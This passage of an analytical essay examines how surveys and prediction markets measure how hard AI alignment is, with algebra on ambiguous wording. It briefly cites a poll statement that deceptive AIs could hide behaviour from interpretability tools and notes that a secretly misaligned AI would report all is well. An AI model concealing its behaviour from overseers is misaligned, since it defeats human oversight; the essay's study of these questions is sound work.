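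Of the six senses of "hard", the wording best fits difficulty relative to other AI problems, probably measured by the effort needed, because researchers who call a problem hard usually mean that it will take a lot of work or new ideas. Russell's description of what optimising systems "will often" do hints at failure by default, and the word "perfectly" hints at reliability. But hardly anything in the text would make respondents think about the chance of solving the problem in time, and nothing would make them think about whether companies would adopt a solution. This is an inference from the text, and people who expect AGI soon may have had a deadline in mind anyway. Still, citing the 57% as evidence that AI researchers expect alignment to fail relies on a sense of "hard" that the wording barely suggests.

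### "Other problems in AI"

The problems that AI researchers work on differ enormously in difficulty. The 2023 survey also asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. According to the journal article by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave all but six at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Folding laundry was one of the tasks they expected sooner. They thought it would be 17 years before AI could wire a new house, 19 before it could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and 27 before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

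Suppose a respondent expects Russell's problem to take 20 years. If years are a fair measure of difficulty, the problem is much harder than folding laundry and somewhat easier than an open problem in mathematics, so the respondent can honestly tick "harder" or "easier", depending on which comparison comes to mind. Others may compare it with whatever they work on themselves.

The comparison also changes from one round to the next, and mathematics is now a more dramatic example than the last section's high-school essays. The 27-year forecast pointed to about 2050. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean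 and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, and the survey gave those problems as examples. The proof may not strictly meet the survey's milestone, which requires AI to solve a problem "without more input from humans". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But anyone who used open problems in mathematics as their benchmark for "hard" in 2023 would have to reconsider that benchmark.

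Progress on other AI problems can move the answers in either direction, even if the difficulty of Russell's problem stays the same. Suppose difficulty could be scored, Russell's problem scores 6, and five other problems in AI score 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10. The median of the others is 3, so Russell's problem is harder than a typical one. If researchers solve the three easiest, only the 8 and the 10 remain, and Russell's problem is now easier than both. If instead AI quickly solves the 8 and the 10, and people decide that these should have scored 2 and 4, Russell's problem becomes the hardest of the six.

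Proving the Riemann hypothesis looks more like the second case. If a future round of the survey finds that more researchers call Russell's problem "harder", one explanation will be that many other things turned out easier than they expected.

### Important and hard, but no more valuable to work on

In 2023, 54% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. AI Impacts reports that 39% thought it as valuable and 30% less valuable. So at least 23% of respondents, more than two fifths of those who gave one of the top two importance ratings, did not think the problem more valuable to work on today than others.

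Part of the gap may come from the answer scales. Somebody who thinks most problems in AI are very important can consistently call this one both "very important" and "as valuable" as the rest. Other respondents may think the work is premature, because people will understand highly advanced AI better once it is closer. They may think the problem is intractable, with no approach worth trying yet. Or they may think it needs no extra work, either because enough people already work on it or because ordinary progress in AI will solve it. AI Impacts allows for this last possibility in its separate question about AI safety research, which excludes whatever improving AI capabilities already achieves.

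*Expert Survey* (2025) separates some of these judgements. It ranks 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by their "promise", which is importance multiplied by tractability. If both are scored from 1 to 5, an area with an importance of 5 and a tractability of 2 gets 10, and ranks below an area with an importance of 3 and a tractability of 4, which gets 12. The Russell question has no equivalent of tractability. Its hardness item comes closest, but a very hard problem can have an obvious next step, and work on an easier one may have to wait for data that nobody has yet.

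In their journal article, Grace and colleagues say that respondents have come to rate the problem as more important, "urgent" and difficult since 2016. "Urgent" is how they interpret the question about value. That interpretation fits respondents who think the work is premature but not those who think the problem is intractable, because someone could consider the problem very urgent and still see nothing useful to do about it today.

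"Important" is ambiguous too. In the 2023 results, only 13% of respondents counted Russell's problem among the most important in the field. One blogger, thinking of the stakes, called it crazy not to. A commenter replied online with a remark by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who held that a problem is important when you have "a reasonable attack" on it, whatever its consequences, and gave time travel as one example of an unimportant problem. A researcher who uses the word as Hamming did could believe that Russell's problem might kill everyone and still not call it important, because it is so hard.

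The blogger's reading seems closer to what the survey asks, because the survey has a separate question about the value of working on the problem, which would be nearly redundant if "important" already meant "ready to be worked on". But respondents are researchers, and many researchers choose their problems in Hamming's way. Another commenter pointed out that researchers can lose their funding after a few years without results, so successful ones routinely avoid problems that are too big. It is therefore also unclear whether "valuable" means valuable to the world or to the person doing the work.

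Even so, 70% of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 AI Impacts question said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now. That question covers a much wider range of work, including making AI systems easier to interpret, and compares it with present efforts rather than with other problems in AI. Respondents could therefore want more safety research without thinking it deserves priority over everything else.

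### How much mixed readings could matter

A little algebra shows how much the 57% could conceal. Let w be the share of respondents who used one particular sense of "hard", such as effort needed. Let p be the proportion of them who answered "harder" or "much harder", and let q be the same proportion among everyone else. Then

0.57 = wp + (1 − w)q

and therefore

p = (0.57 − (1 − w)q) / w.

Nobody knows q, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting q to 1 gives the lowest possible value of p, and setting it to 0 gives the highest:

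(0.57 − (1 − w)) / w ≤ p ≤ 0.57 / w

Where the lower limit falls below 0 or the upper limit rises above 1, it is cut off there.

| Share using the sense (w) | Lowest possible p | Highest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 90% | 52% | 63% |
| 80% | 46% | 71% |
| 50% | 14% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% |

If 80% of respondents were thinking about effort, between 46% and 71% of those people answered "harder" or "much harder". If only half were, the range is 14% to 100%. If fewer than 43% were, the range is 0% to 100%, so the total gives no information about how they answered. The 57% total guarantees that most people who used a particular sense gave one of those two answers only if more than 86% of respondents used that sense.

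These limits apply only to the people who used the sense in question. An estimate of how all respondents would have answered a question about effort also has to allow for the others, who might have answered differently if they had thought about effort. With w at 80%, the possible range for the whole sample is 37% to 77%.

The extremes are unlikely, because they require everyone who used another sense to give the same kind of answer. If instead between 40% and 70% of them answered "harder" or "much harder", p is between 54% and 61% when w is 80%, and between 44% and 74% when w is 50%. Mixed readings therefore add little uncertainty about p if most respondents understood the question in the same way, but a lot if only half did. AI Impacts has never asked respondents which sense they used, so w is unknown.

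Changes over time have the same weakness. Suppose that some respondents think about effort and the rest think about reliability, and that in every round 20% of the first group and 70% of the second answer "harder" or "much harder". If the share thinking about reliability grows from 26% in 2016 to 74% in 2022, the total giving those answers rises from 33% to 57%. AI Impacts found the same rise, but in this example it happens without anyone becoming more pessimistic.

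But in the example, nearly half of respondents in 2022 would have to read the question differently from how respondents read it in 2016. Even if everyone who used one sense answered "harder" and nobody who used the other did, the share using each sense would have to shift by 24 percentage points. Since the passage stayed the same, something outside the survey would have to cause that shift. The broader use of "alignment" described in the first section might explain some of the rise, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it. The apparent stability between 2022 and 2023 is also uncertain, because a change in opinion could have cancelled out a change in how respondents read the question.

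### What a vague question can still reveal

A defender of the survey can reply that answers can reveal a broad attitude even if respondents don't share a precise definition. AI Impacts wrote in 2017 that, before the first round, it was hard to tell whether the AI researchers who voiced concern were "a loud minority" or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". The Russell question was good enough to help settle that.

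The algebra supports part of this reply. In 2023, only 13% of respondents called the problem easier or much easier than others. If half of all respondents used a particular sense of "hard", at most 26% of that group can have given those answers, and if 80% used it, the maximum is 16%. So the finding that few AI researchers consider Russell's problem easier than others holds even if respondents differed a lot in what they meant by "hard", though the finding that a majority consider it harder is much less robust to such differences.

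Even on this reply, the 57% does not measure how difficult alignment is. Anthropic can't use a broad attitude to work out which of its three scenarios it is in, nor can donors use it to work out whether another year of research would help. Grace argues in the October 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts that policy decisions rest on guesses about the future anyway, so the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is deciding. That is a good reason to ask AI researchers what they think, but policymakers can use the researchers' guesses only if they know what the guesses are about.

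The answers also don't change as a single attitude would. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who placed the problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%, which suggests less concern. But the share who thought it less valuable to work on than other problems also fell, from 40% to 30%, which suggests more. Neither change is likely to be due to chance.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity elsewhere in the survey. They asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve, and note that respondents might find a scenario concerning because it would be especially disastrous, because it is especially likely, or both. Their results offer "no way to disambiguate" the two. They don't give a similar warning about the hardness question, although it is at least as ambiguous.

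## The case for asking safety researchers narrower questions

AI Impacts asked people who mostly work on other things one broad question about difficulty. A survey could instead ask alignment researchers separately about the different things "hard" can mean. They would not need Russell's passage to know what the problem is. If the question were whether research will finish in time, for example, Ines and Tomas would be less likely to interpret it differently.

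Choosing better-informed respondents does not make the wording clearer, though. Several surveys have asked people who know the subject well questions almost as vague as those AI Impacts asked.

### Polls from 2026

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls in June and July 2026. In July, 14 researchers answered privately before CaML opened the polls to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do good as effectively as possible. The readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements. Anyone could vote, so there is no response rate. People answered on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), and CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) reports the averages.

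One statement about s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) was that the field was making good progress and "research is on track". Only 3 of 73 voters agreed, the average was −2.0, and the researchers also disagreed on average. But the statement does not specify what research is on track to achieve, or by when. One respondent wrote that the answer "Depends a lot on how good progress is defined".

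Another statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Of the forum voters, 84% agreed. The researchers were split, and their answers averaged +0.4 but varied widely. One thought that AIs would manage this only if developers trained them under strong pressure to do so, or gave them a lot of control over the training of their successors. Responses to this statement are more useful than a general rating of difficulty because they are about whether one method will fail, and this researcher's reply names conditions that others could test.

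The June polls, published as *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), had a statement about alignment in general: "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.) When a reader pointed out that people use "alignment" very differently, Miles Tidmarsh, one of the organisers, replied in the comments that "robust alignment" was deliberately vague and was meant to include each respondent's view of how hard alignment is. His colleague Jasmine Brazilek also explained in the comments that people should disagree with the statement if they thought later training was sufficient or if they thought alignment needed a new paradigm.

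The "disagree" end therefore combines some of the most optimistic respondents with some of the most pessimistic. Someone who thinks a little extra training will align any model belongs there. So does the researcher Michael Dickens, who commented that he does not expect any current approach to work. The average doesn't measure how hard respondents think alignment is, even if they are all experts.

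The word "tractable" caused similar trouble. Tristan Katz disagreed with a June statement that research into the suffering of digital minds is "sufficiently tractable to work on", because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI systems. He also argued that extra researchers would add little. Dawn Drescher did not know whether the risk that the research could backfire should count against its tractability or against the size of the problem. Tidmarsh replied that it should count against tractability, but people who voted without reading his reply may have counted it differently.

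Two other surveys from 2026 questioned specialists but did not ask how hard alignment is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see how the group answered, and can then revise. The experts rated how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not how feasible it would be to reduce the risks. Misalignment was one of the areas where they disagreed more. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research on human subjects. The most direct question about alignment as a whole is older than both surveys.

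### Is alignment research on track?

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, asked people in the field how far they agreed with this claim: "Current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI". The five options ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* concludes that alignment researchers generally do not think the field is on track. ("EA" is effective altruism.)

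About 125 people answered. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, so this survey has no response rate either. Respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. But most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

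AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent, defined as an alignment researcher with current grant funding. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports donations of a little over $3,720, enough for 93 people. So perhaps a quarter of the sample did not meet the company's definition or did not claim the donation. AE Studio kept everyone in the analysis and found that stricter criteria made no statistical difference to its main results.

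Of the six senses of "hard", the statement best fits the chance of solving alignment in time. It improves on the Russell question by including a deadline, but the date of that deadline depends on when each respondent expects AGI to arrive. Most did not expect it within five years. A respondent could also disagree because they think current research is going badly, yet still expect new approaches or help from AI to solve alignment in time. AE Studio also did not define "solve" or ask for a probability, so "somewhat disagree" could come from someone who puts the chance of success at 40% or at 10%.

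AE Studio has since stated the result more strongly. On its website, the company says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers think "today's methods will solve the problem before AGI". In an earlier version of the text, it attributed the figure to a survey of "top alignment researchers" and linked to the 2024 report.

Someone can doubt that today's methods will solve alignment and still believe that current research is on track to solve it. A cancer researcher might similarly think that today's drugs will never cure a certain tumour but that current research is on track to find one that will. An alignment researcher with the equivalent view would agree with the 2024 statement and reject the later one. If the "one in ten" counts the people who agreed in 2024, it also leaves out everyone who chose the middle option, who had not said that the research would fail. Most people in the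 sample had been in the field for less than two years, so calling them "top" is generous.

The website also uses the present tense for answers from early 2024. Some safety researchers have become more optimistic since then, including Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple. Transformer reports that researchers are building "model organisms", real models in toy settings where misalignment is easy to study, to practise on failures before they matter. Others may have become more pessimistic because AGI now seems closer, and nobody knows how the same people would answer today.

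More accurately, in early 2024, fewer than one in ten of about 125 people in alignment research agreed that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI. Readers can check this in the anonymised answers, which AE Studio has published alongside the code for its *alignment survey dashboard*. The company specialises in neglected approaches to alignment, which look more attractive if the popular ones are failing, and it discloses this interest in its report.

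AE Studio also asked about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. The result appears near the end of the report but is not on the website. Respondents were more hopeful than they had predicted their colleagues would be, and in AE Studio's words were at least "explicitly not pessimistic". The two results are compatible, because significant progress is much easier to achieve than a solution. But a journalist who had only one result could write a very different article from a journalist who had only the other, which is a good reason to ask both questions.

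### Two probabilities from 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, asking for probabilities instead of agreement. The recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four of them (about 38%) replied. He published the answers as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*.

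Both questions asked for the probability that the future will have "drastically less" value than it could have had. One gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

| | Too little safety research | AI not doing what deployers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 30% |
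| Mean | about 30% | about 40% |
| A very low pair of answers | 1.9% | 2% |
| A very high pair of answers | 98% | 96% |

In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centres would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the one about research. Of the 19 respondents who said they worked on technical safety or strategy at those organisations, 11 (58%) did.

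Neither number is the probability that alignment is hard. Bensinger explains in his notes that the question about research compares our future with one in which humanity makes a huge effort. He suggests imagining ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 subjective years, or two million researcher-years, before AGI arrives.

Suppose *a* is the risk of losing most of the future's value to misaligned AI, given the effort that people will actually make, and *h* is the same risk after the huge effort. The answer to the question about deployers' intentions should then be *a*. The answer to the question about research should be roughly *a* − *h*, the part of the risk that the extra work would remove. (This assumes that the extra work never causes a disaster, and that its only benefit is to reduce misalignment.) Here are some invented cases:

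| What the respondent believes | *a* | *h* | Answer about research | Answer about intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Alignment takes enormous work, and people will do it | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Alignment takes enormous work, and people won't do it | 60% | 5% | 55% | 60% |
| Alignment is impossible | 60% | 60% | 0% | 60% |

Someone who thinks alignment is easy gives the same answers as someone who thinks it takes enormous work but expects people to do it. A respondent who thinks alignment is impossible gives the lowest answer about research, because they believe no amount of it would help.

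The two answers are more informative together, because subtracting the answer about research from the answer about intentions gives *h*, the risk that would remain after two million researcher-years. The two means differ by about ten percentage points, so on average respondents thought roughly this much risk would remain. This difference comes closer to measuring intrinsic difficulty than anything in the AI Impacts survey.

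Unfortunately, *h* combines several kinds of difficulty. One respondent who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the gap. Two concern adoption: whoever builds the AI may implement the solution poorly or not at all, and alignment may always reduce capability and so lose out to competition. The third is that alignment may be impossible. Another respondent, who answered 10% and 12%, thought that the people who build AGI might not follow the research.

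Some respondents also gave a higher answer about research than about intentions, which would make *h* negative. One, who answered 73% about research and 70% about intentions, was counting AI dangers that have technical solutions but are not alignment problems. Another, who answered 10% and 5%, thought that such an enormous effort might also fix failures of coordination between people. Both readings of the question are sensible, but under either one, *h* can't be calculated by subtracting the answers.

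Respondents interpreted the questions very differently despite Bensinger's three explanatory notes. One answered 15% to the question about research, assuming the researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever was building AGI, but would have answered about 30% if the researchers built the system themselves. Another answered 50% to the question about intentions but preferred something like 15% on "the most plausible narrow reading". Both differences are larger than the gap between the two medians.

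Bensinger at least gave respondents a comment box, where they wrote down what they had assumed, and he published their comments. AI Impacts' table of ticks for "harder" and "much harder" doesn't show what its respondents assumed.

### What another $10 million would buy

The 2025 survey of research priorities mentioned in the previous section divides the subject into much smaller areas. Its organisers invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written key papers in those areas, and 53 (about 10%) took part. Each person rated only areas they knew about.

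*Expert Survey* defines importance and tractability precisely. An area is important if solving its core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk that AI causes severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). It is tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. An area's promise is the product of its two average ratings, so it can be at most 25.

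Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for example, averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, for a score of 19.70. Two areas closer to the core of alignment scored lower. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows, averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, for a score of 13.8. Iterated distillation and amplification, a plan for using AI assistants to help people train and supervise more capable successors, averaged 4.00 and 3.22, for a score of 12.9. Respondents apparently thought that solving these problems would matter a good deal, but were less sure that $10 million would lead to much progress.

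Here "tractable" describes the next step rather than the whole problem. Ten million dollars might buy excellent progress on monitoring even if a full solution would cost a thousand times as much. So the survey does not exactly isolate any of the six senses of difficulty, though it comes closest to effort needed. Its organisers acknowledge that a two-year horizon counts against slow or expensive research.

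This also explains how specialists can be pessimistic in one survey and optimistic in another. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability, while AE Studio's respondents mostly doubted that the field would finish before AGI. A person can consistently think that work in one area is important and tractable but doubt that the whole field will finish in time.

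The exact ranking is fragile. The 105 areas received an average of about five assessments each, and the organisers dropped 29 areas because too few people had rated them. The top area, forecasting new capabilities as models grow, scored 21.25, and its perfect 5 for importance came from only three people. If one of them had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have fallen to third place. Multiplying the ratings also treats the steps from "neutral" to "agree" and from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal, which nobody has shown.

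None of these surveys includes a question about how much work alignment needs in total. One way to ask would be to use Chris Olah's scale, which runs from the steam engine to P versus NP and beyond. *How hard a problem is alignment* uses that scale, gives its author's own answer and asks readers for theirs. It puts the cost of the Apollo programme at roughly $200 billion in current money, which would give respondents a definite amount for comparison. A survey could simply ask how many billions of dollars, or how many researcher-years, alignment will take.

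### Readers who objected to "solving" alignment

The AI risk microdynamics survey, a ten-minute questionnaire on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to break the problem into parts for a different purpose: to get numbers for an economic model of AI risk. Such a model needs separate estimates for events such as whether people solve alignment before AGI and whether a misaligned AGI would then disempower humanity. Because the invitation was open to anyone interested, the survey has no meaningful response rate, and its respondents were not necessarily specialists.

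Among other objections, a reader who took the survey pointed out that solving the alignment problem does not mean being able to create a provably aligned AGI. A developer might have an AGI that behaves well and good reasons to trust it, but no proof. Someone who requires proof will give a much lower probability of success than someone who requires only good evidence.

The reader also had trouble with the division into steps. The survey asked about a test that would detect misalignment, and the reader expected such a test to need transparency tools far better than today's. Those tools would also help people align AI, so it would be a mistake to model the test and the solution as independent.

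Suppose there is a 50% chance that people solve alignment in time and a 50% chance that they develop a reliable test in time. The chance of getting neither is 25% if the two are independent, but 50% if both depend entirely on the same breakthrough in transparency. Two economists with different assumptions about this dependence could put the same survey answers into their models and get risks that differ by a factor of two.

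The reader also thought the question should exclude futures in which AGI already exists, because they expected an aligned superintelligence to produce the test within days of being deployed. Otherwise, a high probability for the test might only mean that the respondent expects AGI to go well.

### Do specialists know more, or just worry more?

People often go into AI safety because they think the problem is serious, so asking them whether it is serious partly measures why they chose the field.

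Selection alone can produce a large gap between specialists and everyone else, even before the specialists learn anything from their work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers think alignment is very hard, and 10% of those 200 go into safety research, compared with 1% of the other 800. The safety field then has 28 people, and 20 of them (71%) think alignment is very hard, compared with 20% of the original group.

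*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who chose to attend an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of AI causing human extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60%. The median among AI researchers was 5% on the similar AI Impacts question from which the organisers adapted theirs. The paper attributes much of the difference to self-selection, but the wording, answer format and date also differed.

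Specialists also select themselves by topic. CaML asked whether, at the margin, work on s-risks in AI is more important than work on existential risks. On average, the researchers agreed (+1.2) and the forum voters disagreed (−1.2). CaML says some of the researchers work mainly on s-risks, and the panel is probably more interested in s-risks than alignment researchers in general are. A different panel of researchers might have disagreed.

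Non-response adds to the problem, since 73 of the roughly 117 people Bensinger contacted did not reply. Bensinger works at MIRI, whose researchers are unusually pessimistic, but he found little sign that his colleagues were heavily overrepresented. They made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* still suspected that knowing who was asking had influenced some people. Since the median answer about research was 20%, at least 22 or so of the people contacted, about 19%, gave a probability of 20% or higher, whatever the others think. Calling 20% the typical view of the whole group requires an assumption about those who did not reply.

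Selection can also make alignment look more tractable. People who think alignment is easy or hopeless have little reason to spend a career on it, so those who stay are likely to think that it is a serious problem and that they can do something about it. Selection should therefore raise their estimates of both danger and tractability. The research-priorities survey is especially exposed to the bias towards tractability, because it recruited people who had written leading papers in each area and encouraged them to rate the areas they knew best. Its organisers could not check whether people favoured their own work, because the answers were anonymous.

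The best argument for asking specialists is that other people may not know what the question is about, as Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts suggests. A large, representative sample helps little if many respondents are guessing what the problem is. Specialists can also judge details better. Few people outside the field could say under what conditions a model might learn to fool interpretability tools, as one of CaML's panellists did.

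Safety researchers' expertise helps most with questions about particular methods and least with overall probabilities of disaster. Knowing how interpretability tools work clearly helps a researcher predict how they will fail. It helps much less in predicting whether governments will act, when AGI will arrive or whether companies will pay for safety, and an overall probability depends on all of these.

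Experts can also mean different things by "alignment". In her comment on CaML's June polls, Drescher wrote that people interested in decision theory and the foundations of agency have "something really sophisticated in mind" when they talk about alignment, which she called good but very, very hard. Others just mean an AI that acts rather like a well-intentioned person. A newcomer may not know either definition, while an expert may know both and be strongly attached to one, so two experts' answers can differ more than two newcomers' would.

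Researchers could learn more by asking safety specialists and other AI researchers the same narrow questions. If the two groups disagreed about the danger but agreed about whether a particular method works, a plausible explanation would be that people already worried about AI are more likely to specialize in safety. If they also disagreed about the method, and the gap shrank once everyone had read the evidence, a difference in knowledge would be the better explanation. As further steps, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recommends a Delphi study on how effective and tractable different mitigations are, and adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design research together.

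Some respondents want the questions to be even more precise. Vasco Grilo, commenting on CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, wrote that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. He would clarify each question until it was fit to publish on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and accept that fewer people would answer. One of CaML's organisers agreed that the polls needed the right amount of detail, but warned that more clarification might make them less accessible.

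## The case for tying the question to an event: prediction platforms on whether alignment will be solved

Vasco Grilo complained about a statement in CaML's polls about AI benchmarks becoming useless. He wanted to know whether this meant 90%, 99% or 99.9% of them, whether it meant today's benchmarks or those of some later year, and how useless they had to be. A survey can leave these questions open because nobody has to judge whether the answers were right. On a forecasting platform, somebody eventually has to decide whether the answer was yes or no, and people with something to lose want to know beforehand how that person will decide.

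Metaculus scores forecasters on how close their probabilities came to the outcome and publishes a combined community forecast. On Manifold, people mostly use play money to buy Yes and No shares in an event. A Yes share pays out only if the event happens, so its price works as an estimate of the event's probability.

The best argument for asking about events is that people's answers differ when, and only when, their expectations differ. Ines and Tomas from the first section should put the same probability on any clearly described event, whatever they each mean by "hard". Mara, who expects a takeover, would give a very different number.

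The process can also expose an ambiguity before it causes problems. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Traders in Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* soon asked whose list of core challenges counted, since a problem that Yudkowsky considers technical might look political to OpenAI. The market's creator ruled that Yudkowsky's did. Someone also asked what would happen if Yudkowsky died, and the answer was that the market would be void. Respondents to the Russell question each had to settle such things for themselves.

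### Who gets to say that alignment is solved

The Yudkowsky market relied on a named person's opinion. This makes the question definite, but it measures the chance of meeting his standard, which is famously high. One trader could not think of an uncertain market that should be priced lower. The market resolved No in May 2024, after OpenAI had closed the team. The creator had wanted Yudkowsky to give the verdict directly but accepted a retweet instead.

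Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* used technical milestones instead. Its creator wanted a breakthrough as significant for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. Examples included finding the circuit that does addition in GPT-3, an early language model, and editing it to introduce specific errors, or detecting deceptive alignment in a language model and identifying the circumstances under which it develops in training. Of the six senses of "hard", this question comes closest to effort needed, because it concerns how soon researchers will have large new insights. But the list ended with anything the creator would recognise on an "I know it when I see it" basis, so the outcome also depended partly on one person's opinion.

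This market also resolved No in May 2024, because its rules required that if the team dissolved. Leike, who had co-led the team, moved to Anthropic, but a breakthrough by him or his former colleagues elsewhere could not have counted. Both markets closed about ten months into a four-year plan, and neither result is much evidence of how hard alignment is. *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records the slang term "rulescuck" for someone who loses an otherwise prescient bet on a technicality.

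Other questions depend on an announcement by the developer. *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023), a Metaculus question, uses OpenAI's own deadline of mid-2027. The question stayed open after OpenAI disbanded the team working on the problem, and the forecast was 1% in both September 2025 and June 2026. The obvious explanation is that superintelligence alignment is too hard to solve by then, but OpenAI could also solve it and be too cautious to say so, or wrongly announce that it had.

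Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* has much more careful criteria. For a Yes, OpenAI must say before 2030 that its existing techniques would produce a safe and aligned superintelligence, with more than 95% confidence and no public disagreement among its senior leaders. A plan in which each generation of AI aligns the next also counts if the leaders are confident enough that it will work, but the answer is No if they only think it is a good enough bet to try. The 95% threshold makes this partly a question about reliability, although a one in twenty chance of failure would be far too high in most safety engineering.

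Manifold also has a market on the opposite statement, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, which resolves Yes if OpenAI admits after 2027 that it has not solved the problem, even if it adds that it expects to do so soon. Traders gave 21% to the first statement and 23% to the second. If these probabilities are right, there is at least a 56% chance that OpenAI makes neither statement. The markets had only 12 and 24 traders, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the answer to such a question depends largely on whether the company makes any statement at all.

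The small Anthropic market from the first section has the same weakness. Excluding the 29% for no statement, traders put 79% on the intermediate scenario, 15% on the optimistic and 6% on the pessimistic. The last figure may be low partly because a company that reached the pessimistic conclusion would have to tell the world not to build its main product. *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* does have the unusual virtue of separating technical difficulty from adoption. If Anthropic announced that fairly naive techniques were enough but feared that other developers wouldn't use them, the market would resolve as optimistic.

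Some forecast questions depend on the judgment of experts as a group. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from April 2022, discusses a question on whether the control problem will be considered solved before the first AGI. The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping AI safe, such as restricting what it can do. Forecasters put the chance at 10%. By October 2024 the forecast was 1%, and the question was explicitly about "weak" AGI. A newer question, Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider* (2025), is about the share of experts who will call the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. Because it is a forecast about a survey, it can have the same ambiguity that prediction platforms were supposed to remove. If half the experts in 2029 take "sufficient" to mean for the models on sale and half for superintelligence,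 the forecasters will have predicted a mixture of the two.

Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* has the most elaborate criteria of this kind, and its ten traders put the chance of a Yes at 35%. It is due to resolve a year after Metaculus recognises an AGI, based mainly on what three leading AIs say when the question's creator asks them whether at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on a clear plan for making further progress safe. The plan must be about as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the moon landing. The creator will check the AIs' verdict against discussions among human experts, and expects falling forecasts of doom to confirm a Yes. These checks are needed because a secretly misaligned AI would have good reason to report that all was well. The question also depends on adoption, because developers must agree on the plan. If one company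 had a perfect method but its rivals refused to accept it, the answer would be No.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposes a standing "resolution council" that would make subjective judgements where no public source could settle a question. It also marks some questions as probably unresolvable, but describes the line between these and ordinary forecasting questions as fairly arbitrary.

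Finally, a question can resolve on whether people are still alive. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) has 33 questions on topics such as poverty, growth and nuclear deterrence, and most of them assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. An exception is *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which stood at 2% in October 2025. The criterion is easy to apply, but it mixes all six senses of "hard" with many things that have nothing to do with alignment. People might survive because AGI turned out to be weak, or because governments locked it up. One suggested answer to Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed* is that alignment is never "solved" but people mitigate the problem well enough.

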